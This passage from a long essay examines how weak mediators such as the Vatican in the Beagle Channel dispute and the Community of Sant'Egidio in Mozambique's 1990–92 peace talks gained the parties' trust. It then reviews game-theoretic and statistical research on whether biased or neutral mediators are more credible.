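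Laudy therefore calls the Pope a neutral mediator with leverage. He lacked the usual kind, because he could neither reward nor punish a government, but he had a following in both countries. The Church mobilised it with rallies, pilgrimages and special masses, and even dictators had to take some notice. A pope has that kind of influence only where large numbers of people care what he thinks. Muzas (2023), in *A Bottle of Wisdom, a Barrel of Prudence*, instead calls the Holy See a weak mediator that succeeded through confidentiality, patience and flexibility. The two descriptions suit different stages. The Pope's standing with Catholics probably counted for most in 1978 and 1981, when he needed a quick answer from both governments. Muzas's description better fits the long deadlocks between crises, when there was not much to do except keep the talks going.

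The Vatican could be more patient than most governments. Samoré told the parties that they would need "a bottle of wisdom, a barrel of prudence, and an ocean of patience". A president mediating the dispute would probably have wanted a result before the next election, and might have forced a decision while Argentina was still likely to respond with troops. The political scientist Stephen Stedman has advised mediators to admit when they are failing and leave, because the parties may not value mediation until they lose it. Laudy accepts that this advice may suit a war already under way, but thinks it is dangerous when the mediator is protecting a fragile peace.

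The Falklands war gives some idea of what the junta might have done in the Beagle Channel without the Vatican's mediation. Avila and Arraes note that Argentina planned to occupy the Beagle islands and then reopen negotiations from a position of strength, and that its rulers reasoned in much the same way when they invaded the Falklands. The comparison isn't exact, since Chile had marines dug in on the Beagle islands and Argentina had different leaders by 1982. But to seize the Beagle islands, those leaders would have had to break a promise to the Pope and abandon a negotiation in Rome, and they did neither.

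## Sant'Egidio and the peace in Mozambique

In July 1990 the Community of Sant'Egidio brought Mozambique's government and the Renamo rebels to its headquarters in Rome. The community had none of the Pope's standing with governments and had never run a peace negotiation. Mozambique's government had not yet recognised Renamo as a political force and commonly called its members bandits. Twenty-seven months later the two sides signed an agreement in Rome that ended the war.

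### The war and its sponsors

Frelimo, the movement that had fought the Portuguese, took power when Mozambique became independent in 1975 and soon declared itself a Marxist-Leninist party. It supported guerrillas fighting white-minority rule in neighbouring Rhodesia, and in 1977 Rhodesia's intelligence service began to arm and train Renamo in retaliation. When Rhodesia became Zimbabwe in 1980, South Africa took over sponsoring Renamo because Frelimo also backed the African National Congress. Zimbabwe's new government later sent thousands of troops to fight on Frelimo's side. Vines, who did fieldwork in Mozambique and in Rome during the peace talks, writes in a 2018 study for the British government (*Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*) that Renamo grew from 76 fighters in 1977 to over 20,000 by 1992. Renamo became notorious for mutilating civilians, and a study of former combatants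 found that it had forced 87% of its soldiers to join. Estimates of the war's death toll range from hundreds of thousands to a million.

### How the community got to know both sides

Frelimo, which regarded the Catholic Church as a servant of the colonial regime, closed churches, expelled missionaries and nationalised Catholic schools and hospitals. In 1976 Jaime Gonçalves, a young Mozambican churchman in Rome, befriended members of Sant'Egidio. After he became Bishop of Beira, Mozambique's second city, he told them what was happening to the churches.

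The Italian Communist Party had influence with Mozambique's Marxist government, which Sant'Egidio, a Catholic group, did not. Andrea Riccardi, the community's founder, arranged for Gonçalves to meet the party's leader, Enrico Berlinguer, who offered to press Frelimo to ease its restrictions. In a separate account of the community's part in the peace, Vines says he thinks these contacts were instrumental in opening its dialogue with the government.

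In 1984 Riccardi and Matteo Zuppi, a priest in the community, went to the capital, Maputo, to discuss aid with officials. Shipments of food and medicine followed by air and sea. Armed attackers killed two members of the community during these years. According to the Berkley Center's *Mozambique* (2013), a Georgetown University case study, the scale of the gifts surprised the government, which began to meet the community's representatives even though some people remained suspicious. Mario Marazziti, the community's spokesman, later wrote in *America*, a Catholic magazine, that the community passed the government's "exam" through its aid.

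Humanitarian work gave the community a reason unrelated to the war to keep visiting ministers, much as relief work kept the Quakers in touch with both sides in the Biafran war. Aid also helped build contacts at village level. Pier Maria Mazzola, an Italian missionary in the northern province of Nampula, recalls that Renamo wanted the health care his mission provided and in return let the missionaries preach. A local commander eventually gave them a permit to travel in his zones. Once they had contacts on both sides, the missionaries began to report abuses to senior commanders, who several times disciplined soldiers or moved them away.

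Sending aid with Frelimo's permission could have made Sant'Egidio look friendly to Frelimo, but it also dealt with Renamo over prisoners. In 1982 it helped negotiate the release of priests and nuns whom Renamo was holding, in what Vines considers its first direct contacts with the rebels. A few years later it persuaded the government to free Giocondo Pagliara, an Italian friar whom Frelimo had accused of being a treasurer for Renamo.

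At the end of 1987 Zuppi met Artur da Fonseca, who presented himself as Renamo's representative in Europe. To find out whether the rebel leadership backed da Fonseca, Zuppi asked him to have Renamo release a Portuguese nun it had recently kidnapped. She was free by the following April. Only someone with real influence over Renamo's fighters could have arranged her release, and Renamo gave up very little by agreeing to it.

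The community also helped Frelimo in its dealings with the Vatican. Achille Silvestrini, who ran the Vatican's foreign affairs, came to Sant'Egidio several times for discreet talks with Mozambican officials. In 1985 President Samora Machel wanted to meet John Paul II but refused to make the formal request that the Holy See requires, and the community arranged the meeting anyway.

### Gonçalves goes to the bush

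Mozambique's own churches opened the way to Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama. *A calling for peace*, by Sengulane, an Anglican bishop, and Gonçalves, gives an insider's account. From 1984 the country's Protestant council repeatedly asked President Machel to talk to the rebels, and he refused. He died in a plane crash in 1986. When the Catholic bishops called for dialogue in 1987, a semi-official newspaper called them "the Apostles of Treason".

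By December 1987 the war was going so badly that the new president, Joaquim Chissano, relented. He told the churches in writing that they could contact "the other side" to persuade it to stop killing, provided that nobody took this as a step towards negotiating with Renamo as a political entity.

In May 1988 Gonçalves and other clergy met Dhlakama in the bush near Gorongosa, in central Mozambique. Chissano was angry that they had gone without telling him first, but their report convinced him that the only way to peace was to talk to Renamo's leaders inside the country.

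In August 1989 the churchmen met Dhlakama in Nairobi. They handed over the government's list of twelve principles without comment and took Renamo's sixteen points back to Maputo. When either side asked them about the other, they refused to answer and told it to ask the other side directly. The Quakers in Nigeria had done nearly the opposite, explaining each leader to the other at length. The churchmen conveyed less information this way, but they were protected from accusations of taking sides, and the two parties still had a reason to meet.

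### Why other hosts would not do

Once both sides accepted talks, they argued about who else should take part. IEEI's *The Road to Peace* (1996), from a Portuguese research institute, explains that the government wanted to talk directly with Renamo, with as little outside involvement as possible, because it considered Renamo an internal matter. At most it would accept an African state, specifically Zimbabwe. Renamo wanted a strong foreign presence that could make the government keep its promises, and suggested the United Nations, Portugal or Kenya.

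Zimbabwe had troops fighting Renamo, and Kenya had been helping Renamo since 1988. Mozambique's Frelimo government would admit Kenya to the talks only if Zimbabwe had equal status, which Renamo refused. According to the Better Evidence Project's *Ending The Armed Conflict In Mozambique*, Frelimo also distrusted the United States, Britain, South Africa and Malawi. Most governments with enough influence to mediate had already supported one side or the other.

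The last attempt by governments took place in Blantyre, Malawi, in June 1990. The British businessman "Tiny" Rowland, chief executive of the conglomerate Lonrho, flew Dhlakama there with a senior Kenyan official, Bethuel Kiplagat. According to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, three Mozambican and three Zimbabwean ministers waited eleven hours for him in a government guest-house. Dhlakama was unwilling to meet ministers of a country that was fighting him, and he never came. Rowland blamed Kiplagat, claiming he had told Dhlakama that the Zimbabweans were planning to assassinate him. A newspaper report of the time, listed in Mozambique History Net's *Dossier MZ-0772*, attributed the failure to disagreements among the rebels.

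Renamo had already sent a telex to Sant'Egidio and the Pope in April 1989, asking for help with a local ceasefire, and Dhlakama had visited Rome early in 1990. In April 1990 a Mozambican minister suggested that the community might support direct talks if Kenya and Zimbabwe failed. Raul Domingos, who ran Renamo's foreign relations, arrived in Rome on 16 June and formally asked Sant'Egidio to mediate. A week later Chissano told the Italian ambassador that he was ready to send a delegation. Italy was hosting the World Cup, and several of the delegates first met informally at a football match.

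### From observers to mediators

Riccardi, Zuppi, Gonçalves and Mario Raffaelli attended the first formal meeting, from 8 to 10 July, only as observers. Raffaelli was a socialist politician representing the Italian government. Riccardi opened the meeting with a saying of John XXIII about looking for what unites people and setting aside what divides them. He told the delegates that they were brothers in one great Mozambican family.

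The two delegations repeated the phrase in their *Joint communiqué* (1990), where they acknowledged each other as compatriots. This suited both sides because the government could talk to members of its own family without recognising a rival power, and Renamo could negotiate as an equal.

In August they tried again to agree on governments to act as mediators, and again failed. In the Community of Sant'Egidio's *A miracle of two fish* (2002), Marazziti describes how they resolved this. The hosts arranged a lunch in the hills near Rome for Domingos and the head of the government delegation, the transport minister Armando Guebuza. In Mozambique the head of the table is entitled to the head of the fish, so the hosts served two whole fish. Over a long afternoon the two men moved towards accepting the four observers as their mediators. Marazziti elsewhere dates the appointment to August 1992, but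 this must be a mistake, because an agreement both parties signed in December 1990 names the four as mediators.

The four mediators had different strengths. Gonçalves had met Dhlakama, and Renamo apparently thought him more impartial than the Cardinal of Maputo. Riccardi and Zuppi's community provided the building and had done favours for both sides for a decade. Raffaelli had the backing of the Italian government, which paid $1 million of the $1.35 million that the talks cost. Marazziti attributes the team's credibility partly to its having "no money to put pressure on the parties", which was true of the community but hardly of the Italian state.

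The community also helped Renamo more than it helped the government. Renamo had few contacts abroad and little experience of politics, and Vines writes that the community helped it turn vague requests into proposals it could put to the government. Kenya gave Renamo officials passports so that they could travel. Some critics accused the community of being too close to Renamo, and others of being too close to the government. But an untrained delegation can't commit itself to much, so coaching Renamo was probably in the government's interest too.

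### Twenty-seven months of talks

The government wanted a ceasefire before it discussed anything else. Renamo wanted to settle the constitution and its own security first, since its army was its only leverage over the government.

The mediators started with a narrower problem, the Zimbabwean troops. Renamo stalled the talks in August 1990. In September it refused to return to them, citing a government offensive, and it came back in October only under international pressure, according to Africa Portal. On 1 December the two sides agreed to confine the Zimbabwean troops to two railway corridors, Beira and Limpopo, which link landlocked Zimbabwe to the coast. Renamo promised to stop attacking the corridors.

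The talks made little other progress for most of 1991. The government had adopted a new constitution that allowed opposition parties, which took away one of Renamo's main causes, and Renamo had no coherent strategy to replace it. Renamo's advisers tried to add a draft constitution written by right-wing American lawyers to the agenda. In October 1991 the two sides signed a preamble that, in Marazziti's view, put their political recognition of each other into effect.

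Churches in Mozambique, Italy and Portugal meanwhile gathered signatures calling for a quicker peace, and Sant'Egidio presented the petition to the delegates at a solemn ceremony. Hundreds of thousands of people had signed it, including relatives of Domingos, who had not heard from him for years.

Renamo's leaders also worried about how they would live after the war. In December 1991 they asked for $3 million, and by June 1992 they wanted $10–12 million. Their final demand, shortly before the ceasefire, was $6–8 million to turn Renamo into a political party. Italy and Lonrho secretly promised money. An Italian diplomat later recalled having "a bag full of cash for eventualities" because demands came in at all hours.

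As the talks turned to military matters in June 1992, the United States, France, Britain and Portugal joined as observers, and the community's role shrank. An American plan had called for summits between leaders and closer involvement of African governments. Vines reports that the mediators agreed to it reluctantly, perhaps because they feared losing momentum or credit. In January, Rowland had already brought Dhlakama together with Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, whose soldiers were fighting Dhlakama's. The meeting nearly collapsed when Dhlakama heard that the Zimbabweans would arrest him, a warning that seems to have come from one of Mugabe's own ministers.

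Chissano and Dhlakama finally met in Rome in August and signed a declaration. The Independent's *Mozambique and Renamo sign deal to end civil war* reported that they had accepted a supervisory role for the United Nations but had not settled the make-up of the army or Renamo's demand to abolish the government's security apparatus. The government wanted a large army and Renamo a small one, and they eventually agreed on 30,000 soldiers, half from each side.

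The signing was set for 1 October, and several African leaders travelled to Rome for it. Dhlakama announced "strong reservations" at the last minute, but South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, apparently talked him into going, according to the Cape Times article *Rebel leader in Rome after talks with Pik* (1992).

The last unresolved question was who would control Renamo's territory until elections could be held. Renamo would lose its security if the government took over before the vote, but the country might split if Renamo kept control. The mediators worked on this for three days without a break. Under their solution, the government was sovereign over the whole country but would appoint local administrators from whichever side held each area. A commission of the mediators and representatives of both sides would settle disputed cases. Chissano and Dhlakama signed the General Peace Agreement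 on 4 October 1992.

### Who checked the promises

The December 1990 *Agreement on a Partial Ceasefire*, which covered the railway corridors, nearly gave the hosts of the talks a role in inspection. It provided for a Joint Verification Commission in Maputo, chaired by one of "the mediators or their representatives", to check that the Zimbabweans stayed in the corridors and that Renamo left them alone. The government and Renamo each appointed three members, Zimbabwe could send three more, and eight other countries took part. Members had diplomatic immunity and freedom of movement, and they reported to the negotiators in Rome.

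In practice Italy's ambassador to Mozambique took the chair, so a government official led the inspections while Riccardi and Zuppi went on hosting the talks.

Renamo soon named 52 places where it said Zimbabwean troops remained outside the corridors. The commission's inspectors visited 18 of them and found no Zimbabweans, according to Fauvet (1991), in *Mozambique pact goes up in smoke*, a report plainly hostile to Renamo. Dhlakama dismissed the commission's work as "nothing" and claimed that there were 25,000 Zimbabweans in the country, some disguised as Frelimo soldiers. No observer had ever put the number above 12,000, and Zimbabwe put it at 5,000.

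Eighteen empty sites do not prove that the other 34 were empty, and soldiers can leave before inspectors arrive. Still, the commission decided by consensus, and even Kenya, a member with strong reason to give Renamo the benefit of the doubt, joined in condemning Dhlakama's position.

Condemnation did not stop Renamo's attacks on the railways. Renamo sabotaged the Limpopo line five times in late February 1991. On 11 March an American official told Dhlakama that the US government was displeased, and Dhlakama reportedly promised to stop. Five days later Renamo attacked a train full of maintenance workers and killed three of them.

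That October Dhlakama promised again to leave the Limpopo line alone. A Renamo official admitted to Africa Confidential (1991) that this was a gesture to please the British government, which was paying for work on the corridor. The inspectors could show who was breaking the truce, but Renamo seems to have cared more about Britain's opinion of Renamo.

The Italian ambassador publicly accused Renamo of violating the agreement, but Renamo kept coming to Sant'Egidio. It may have helped that the accusation came from a diplomat in Maputo rather than from Riccardi or Zuppi, who were hosting the talks.

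After the 1992 agreement, the division of roles became much clearer. The parties asked the United Nations to monitor the accord, and in December the Security Council set up a mission known as ONUMOZ, with up to 7,500 personnel. The mission had to verify the ceasefire, monitor the withdrawal of Zimbabwean and Malawian troops, and oversee the assembly and demobilization of nearly 110,000 fighters. It cost an estimated $331 million up to November 1993, or about a million dollars a day. The entire Rome negotiation cost less than a day and a half of the mission. A lay community could not have done this work, however much both sides trusted it.

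The most serious breach of the agreement came before the mission arrived. Between 17 and 20 October 1992, less than two weeks after the signing, Renamo occupied four towns, which the government retook within a month. Aldo Ajello, who headed the mission, did not press hard for disarmament because he thought forcing it would endanger the peace. Renamo's leader kept an armed guard, and in 2013 Renamo resumed limited fighting. An inspector who is also responsible for keeping the parties in an agreement can be tempted, as a mediator can, to avoid pressing them.

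When fighting resumed in 2015, Renamo asked for international mediators, and Raffaelli and Sant'Egidio returned with support from the European Union. They held five rounds of talks in 2016. President Filipe Nyusi and Dhlakama then grew tired of intrigues, including some in their own delegations, and began dealing with each other directly, which Vines calls the breakthrough.

### What else ended the war

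The IEEI attributes the peace to both sides running out of the means to fight, not to either leadership's conversion to the ideals of peace. The Soviet collapse ended military aid to Frelimo. South Africa, which was in transition from apartheid, cut Renamo's supply lines. Drought and famine in 1991 and 1992 then left Renamo's soldiers unable to live off the land.

The negotiators seemed unmoved by the drought, so it probably mattered because it starved Renamo's army. During a deadlock in September 1992, Gonçalves wondered whether either party felt "any urgency or responsibility because mass starvation threatened".

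Money also helped secure the peace. Vines writes in *The Mozambican peace process in perspective* that Rowland had been paying Renamo for protection since early in the war, and that the Rome talks might well have dragged on without his money. Italian inducements were also needed for the agreement to hold. The government had reason to listen to donors because, by one estimate, foreign aid was close to 90% of the country's national product in 1994.

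Marazziti answers that the Cold War ended everywhere, yet Angola, another former Portuguese colony with a similar war, was still fighting in 2002. This is a fair objection to the view that the peace was inevitable, but it does not show that Sant'Egidio made the difference, because Angola's armies could fund their war with oil and diamonds, while Mozambique's commanders had less and less to plunder.

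The talks opened in July 1990, before the drought, and achieved little until late 1991, when the pressure on both sides became severe. Hardship therefore explains much of why the parties settled. The community gave them a place to negotiate and mediators both sides accepted, after Kenya, Zimbabwe and Malawi had all failed to get them into one room. Participants at a 2012 discussion, summarised in the International Peace Institute's *Mozambique 20 Years After the Peace Agreement* (2012), took much the same view. They thought that outside conditions were ripe and that the community's value lay in repeatedly bringing the parties back to the talks.

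The community's next large initiative concerned Algeria, which had been in a civil war since the army cancelled an election in 1992 that the Islamic Salvation Front was about to win. In January 1995 the Front and other opposition parties met at Sant'Egidio and agreed on a platform for ending the war, but the Algerian government stayed away and rejected the result as foreign interference. Marazziti calls the initiative a "successful failure" and thinks the platform later helped to reduce the violence, but the war went on for years. Both sides in Mozambique had asked the community for help, within about a week of each other, whereas the Algerian government saw its hosting of the opposition as taking part in the conflict. Italy's government feared that somebody would attack the community because of the initiative, and twenty years later soldiers were still guarding its building day and night.

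## What scholars concluded about trust in mediators

The Algerian government rejected Sant'Egidio's initiative because it thought the community had taken a side. Many diplomats believe a mediator must never take sides. Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina over the Falklands in 1982, wrote that an honest broker "must, above all, be neutral". Scholars have argued about whether mediators must be impartial since at least the 1960s, when Oran Young made impartiality part of his definition of mediation. Saadia Touval disagreed in 1975, and later wrote with William Zartman that mediators usually have their own interests and that parties accept them for their leverage.

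### Outsiders, interested powers and insiders

In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) summarises Thomas Princen's 1992 distinction between neutral mediators, who are weak and have no stake in the dispute, and "principal" mediators, who are powerful and have a stake. The Quakers in Nigeria were clearly neutral mediators. The Pope was harder to classify in the Beagle Channel dispute, because he had no stake in the islands but had a large following in both countries.

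Paul Wehr and John Paul Lederach found a third type of mediator in Central America, the "insider-partial" mediator. According to Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, they argued that the local culture favours mediators whom people already know and trust, even those who lean towards one party. Bishop Gonçalves of Beira came close to this type in Mozambique. He had good reason to want a lasting settlement, since he would have to live with it.

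In 1994, in the book that contains the chapters by Sampson and Kraybill, Douglas Johnston and Cynthia Sampson argued that diplomats mostly ignored or misunderstood the good that religion could do in conflicts. But some of the book's seven case studies are not about mediation. In East Germany and the Philippines, for instance, churches helped people who were opposing their own government. These cases show that churches can influence politics, but they do little to explain why two enemies would both trust the same church.

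### Where the trust came from

Writers on mediation credit weak or religious go-betweens with six advantages. The cases from 1962 to 1992 support some of them better than others.

| Claimed source of trust | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No stake in the outcome | The Holy See had no interest in the Beagle islands. Ojukwu trusted the Quakers partly because Biafra was not their mission. | Khrushchev welcomed Cousins, an American campaigner against nuclear tests. Italy paid for most of the Mozambique talks. |
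| Moral standing | Argentina's junta found it hard to say no to the Pope. | Sant'Egidio had little standing with governments when both Mozambican sides turned to it. |
| Earlier service | Sant'Egidio had sent aid to Mozambique and helped to free prisoners on both sides. A Nigerian official helped the Quakers because one of them had found him a summer job. | Western churches lost the trust of Nigeria's government by feeding Biafra. |
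| Secrecy | Nigerian officials listened to Biafran radio to see whether it would mention the Quakers' visit. | Samoré scolded Argentina and Chile in the press, and both kept working with him. |
| Patience | The Vatican stayed with the Beagle dispute for almost six years. | The Quakers worked throughout the Nigerian war and never brought the two leaderships together. |
| Inability to coerce | The Quakers could enter Biafra because their visit did not imply recognition. | Chile's foreign minister wanted a mediator with enough power to restrain Argentina. |

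Earlier service is the best-supported explanation for trust in a mediator. It came before the trust, and several people who trusted a mediator gave it as their reason. Patience seems to matter mainly after both sides have accepted a mediator, and neither Argentina nor Chile named it as a reason for choosing the Vatican. All this evidence is limited because it comes mostly from mediators who were accepted. Those whom governments turned away may have been just as discreet and patient.

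Whether a mediator has a stake also depends on the subject. Quakers may sympathise with both sides in a dispute, but they have firm views on weapons. An essay from the University of St Andrews suggests that their lack of power helps them as mediators but is less useful in disarmament talks, where governments can easily dismiss their values as religious and impractical.

### Why a go-between that only wants peace may not convince anyone

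At some point most mediators tell one side that it must make a concession or the other side will fight. Kydd asks when the listener has reason to believe this. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. It is informative only if the speaker would say something different if the facts were different.

Suppose A and B have to divide 100. A makes one offer, and if B rejects it they fight. War is worth 50 to A. It is worth 40 to B if B is tough and 10 if B is soft, so a tough B accepts 40 or more and a soft B accepts 10 or more. A doesn't know which kind it faces and thinks they are equally likely.

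If A offers 40, B accepts in either case and A keeps 60. If A offers 10, a soft B accepts and leaves A with 90, while a tough B fights and leaves A with 50. If both types are equally likely, A averages 70 by offering 10, so it makes that offer and runs a 50% risk of war. A would offer 40 only if it thought B was more than 75% likely to be tough. Asking B doesn't help, since a soft B gains 30 by pretending to be tough, which is the problem Fearon described.

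Now a go-between joins the example. It cares only about preventing war, and its opinion of B is right four times out of five. If it thinks B is soft and says so, A will offer 10, and there is a one-in-five chance that B is tough and will fight. If it says "tough", A will offer 40 and there will be no war. It will therefore say "tough" whatever it thinks. A can work this out, so A ignores the advice and offers 10, and the risk of war stays at 50%.

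By contrast, a go-between that wants A to do well tells A when it thinks B is soft, because an offer of 10 then gives A 82 on average, compared with 60 for the safe offer. It also tells A when it thinks B is tough, because an offer of 10 would then give A only 58. A can therefore believe either report. War breaks out only when the go-between mistakes a tough B for a soft one, which happens one time in ten. A's average rises only from 70 to 71, but the risk of war falls from 50% to 10%.

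A go-between of this kind can hate war and still be honest. In this example it would tell the truth even if, besides sharing A's losses, it counted a war as a loss to itself of up to 110, more than the whole amount in dispute. Kydd also finds that a mediator can be too biased. If it wanted A to hold out even when A would prefer to concede, it would have a reason to say B was soft when B was tough.

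The example depends on the go-between sometimes being wrong. If it always knew what B was, telling the truth would never cause a war, and a go-between that only wanted peace would have no reason to lie. Fey and Ramsay (2010) make the same point in a note in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*

Kydd's real examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied that the British wouldn't. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have wanted Argentina to believe the warning whether or not it was true. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept NATO's terms. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so Milosevic could take its warning of a ground invasion seriously.

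The Kosovo case can be read in other ways. Kydd cites Andrew Stigler, who argues that Russia's preferences were no longer close to Serbia's and that the threat of invasion was unimportant. Milosevic may also have given in because he saw that Russia would not rescue him, in which case Chernomyrdin's visit mattered more than anything Chernomyrdin said.

Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, a draft of the same article, explains why B might accept a go-between that favours A. A tough B wants one because only A's friend can convince A that B is tough. A soft B would rather refuse. But if people generally take a refusal as a sign of weakness, refusing immediately reveals that B is soft, so B does better to accept and hope that the go-between mistakes it for tough.

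Honest advice can also make war more likely. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is tough. Without advice, A offers 40 and there is no war. If A's friend says B is soft, A thinks B is equally likely to be tough or soft and offers 10, which leads to war if B is tough. The chance that the friend says "soft" and B is tough is 16%, so the risk of war rises from zero to that level. Kydd finds the same effect in his draft, but thinks it matters little in practice because outsiders usually get involved when a party is refusing to concede.

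These conclusions leave out much of what the go-betweens in Rome, Lagos and Buenos Aires did. Kydd acknowledges that mediators also make proposals, shape the agenda, flatter people and offer rewards. In December 1978 Argentina's commanders could see for themselves that the Chilean navy was ready to fight, and they needed the Pope to give them a respectable reason to stop.

### Vouching for the other side

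A may believe that B wants a deal and still fear that B will cheat on it. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd studies when a mediator can remove this fear. In the model, each side decides whether to keep an agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, it gets a payoff that only it knows, and the other side loses. A side is trustworthy if that payoff is 1 or less, because it would rather keep a deal than exploit it. The mediator has seen how each side behaved on some earlier matter and can tell the other.

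A mediator that cares only about getting the two sides to cooperate is again useless. A deal in which one side cheats the other is no worse for the mediator than no deal, so it may as well vouch for everybody. When the parties deal only once, they can believe only a mediator that would rather see no deal than see either side cheated. In the published version of the article, Kydd (2006) requires that the mediator care about the issue, want an outcome somewhere in the middle, and not lose too much from conflict.

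The last condition is hard for pacifists to meet. If a go-between thinks that almost any peace is better than war, each side has to wonder whether it would pass on bad news about the other. The Quakers correctly told Biafrans that they could trust Gowon's amnesty, but a Biafran might reasonably have expected Quakers to say so even if it were false.

Kydd finds that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias, or for indifference to the issue. His example is the trade fairs of the Middle Ages, where private judges kept records of merchants accused of wrongdoing and a trader could look up a stranger before doing business. A judge who vouched for cheats would soon have had no customers. This reasoning favours bodies such as the Holy See and the ICRC, which expect to deal with the same governments for decades.

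But a mediator's good reputation guarantees some statements better than others. If a mediator vouches for a government that then cheats, the victim finds out. A mediator that falsely calls a government tough is much less likely to be caught. In the example, A offers 40, B accepts, and nobody learns whether B would have taken 10. Kydd raises this difficulty in his draft and offers no solution.

Kydd thus concludes in one article that mediators must be biased and in another that unbiased ones are best at building trust, but the articles address different questions. A government that wants to know how far it can push an opponent should ask a friend, while one that wants to know whether the opponent will cheat should ask someone who would hate to see either side cheated. Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Robert Rauchhaus, for example, finds that "neutral" mediators are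 credible about resolve, but his neutral mediator wants an outcome between the two sides' positions, while Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care what the outcome is.

### Mediators who know only what the parties tell them

Kydd assumes that the mediator knows something about one side that the other does not. This is reasonable when the mediator is a state with an intelligence service. When India and Pakistan seemed close to war in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates used American intelligence and war games to show each government that it would gain nothing by fighting. A priest or a Quaker usually knows only what the two sides have said. When the Quakers carried Eni Njoku's secret offer to Gowon in 1968, they had only Njoku's word that it was genuine.

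In the example, suppose the mediator has to ask B whether it is tough. If the mediator reports B's answers honestly and A believes them, a soft B will lie to the mediator for the same reason it would lie to A. If the mediator always says "tough" regardless of the answer, B can safely tell it the truth, but A won't believe the mediator.

Fey and Ramsay prove that when the uncertainty is about what war would cost each side, and nobody can impose a settlement, a mediator without information of its own cannot produce any outcome that the two governments could not reach by talking directly. It makes no difference whom the mediator favours or how often it travels back and forth.

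Their proof shows how the governments could replace the mediator. Any mediator in effect follows a rule that turns the two governments' statements into a recommendation, perhaps with some chance involved. The governments can apply the rule themselves. Each announces whether it is tough or soft and gives a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, drop anything before the decimal point, and use the result as a random draw to pick the outcome. As long as one of them chooses its number at random, the other cannot rig the draw. If either refuses to act on the result, they fight, so neither gains by refusing.

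The theorem compares mediation with direct talks, but many enemies cannot hold direct talks. Fey and Ramsay mention that the United States has no embassy in Iran or North Korea, and that Israeli politics made open negotiation with the PLO difficult before Oslo. In such cases, a go-between who only relays messages can still get the parties as far as direct talks would have. The theorem also does not rule out gains from mediators who set the agenda or offer rewards.

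Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reach a more hopeful result by assuming instead that each government is unsure how strong the other is, and therefore who would win a war. In their model, the two sides talk to the mediator in confidence, and the mediator recommends a settlement that either can refuse. They find that such a mediator can prevent war as often as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision. They say this depends on confidentiality, which simple forms of direct talk cannot provide.

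Horner, Morelli and Squintani explain in *Mediation and Peace* (2010), an earlier version of the paper, that the mediator succeeds by never letting a party know for certain that its opponent is weak. A strong state that was sure of this would turn down a compromise and fight. If the mediator sometimes recommends the same terms against weak and strong opponents, the strong state cannot tell which it faces and may accept. Cardinal Samoré's separate meetings with the Argentine and Chilean delegations worked somewhat like this.

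Kydd had already objected to an older family of models that this one resembles. To get the truth out of B, a mediator has to make lying risky. In the example, it could offer 25 to a B that admits to being soft, and let the talks collapse half the time when B claims to be tough. A soft B that lied would then get 40 half the time and 10, its payoff from war, the other half. That averages 25, so it would gain nothing by lying. But a mediator who wants peace won't want to let the talks collapse, and B knows this. The scheme needs a mediator who will really walk away, whereas the Vatican's great strength in the Beagle dispute was its persistence.

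### What the statistics show

The simplest comparisons favour mediation in general. Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than on their own. Some studies of bias support Kydd. Patrick Regan found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. Christopher Gelpi found that states that started crises between 1918 and 1988 fared worse if the mediator was their ally, which fits the idea that friends can talk each other into concessions. Kydd concedes that many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers, which may have used threats and rewards.

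Burcu Savun's 2008 study is the most relevant to weak mediators. Savun measured how much a mediator was likely to know from its diplomatic missions in the disputing countries, its trade with them and its military alliances. According to Fey and Ramsay, the predicted chance of success was 1.4% for a mediator with no such information, 6% for one with a little, 18.2% at a medium level and 39.7% at a high level. Well-informed mediators were also far more likely to become involved, with a predicted chance of 55.9% compared with 0.6%.

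These differences are big, but knowledge alone may not explain them. A state that trades with both parties and is allied with one of them has leverage as well as knowledge. The measure would also miss some of what humanitarian bodies know. Of the four bodies in this history, only the Holy See has embassies, yet ICRC delegates often see more of a war than any ambassador.

Fey and Ramsay tested their own theorem on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984, each divided into phases. William Dixon had used the same data to show that mediation helps to settle disputes. Fey and Ramsay separated go-betweens who had no independent fact-finding to draw on from the other third parties Dixon had counted as mediators, then compared phases of the same dispute to see what made it more likely to end.

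A third party that provided a meeting place or helped the sides communicate nearly tripled the odds that the dispute would end. Arbitrators, and third parties who got negotiations started, about doubled them. Go-betweens without independent information raised the odds by about half, but this estimate is compatible with anything from a two-fifths reduction to more than a tripling. Fey and Ramsay therefore cannot rule out that such go-betweens help a good deal. The evidence is stronger for meeting places and help with communication, which are usually called good offices and are what a church or charity can most easily provide.

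Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues ran an experiment with 212 students at the University of Maryland, who played Ecuador and Peru in a simulated border dispute. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one who could only relay messages and discuss ideas, and others had one who could also reward or punish them. Only mediators who could reward or punish shortened the crisis and left the players better off. Fey and Ramsay count this as support for their theorem. But pairs with either kind of mediator reached agreement more often than pairs without one, which one would not expect from the theorem.

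In a 2009 article on peace agreements in civil wars, the Swedish political scientist Isak Svensson argued that neutral mediators want the war over and may hurry the parties, while biased mediators insist on terms that protect their own side. He found that agreements with biased mediators more often included terms such as power-sharing and outside security guarantees. Mozambique is a partial exception, since its mediators spent three days and nights on who would run Renamo's territory.

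Evidence about religious mediators as a group is thinner. *Belligerents and Believers* (2013), by Svensson and Naomi Johnstone, examines attempts by explicitly religious organisations to settle or manage armed conflicts through dialogue, but covers only conflicts within states. Religious mediation between two states, as in the Beagle Channel dispute, is too rare for statistical analysis to reveal much.

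### Jobs for a weak and neutral body

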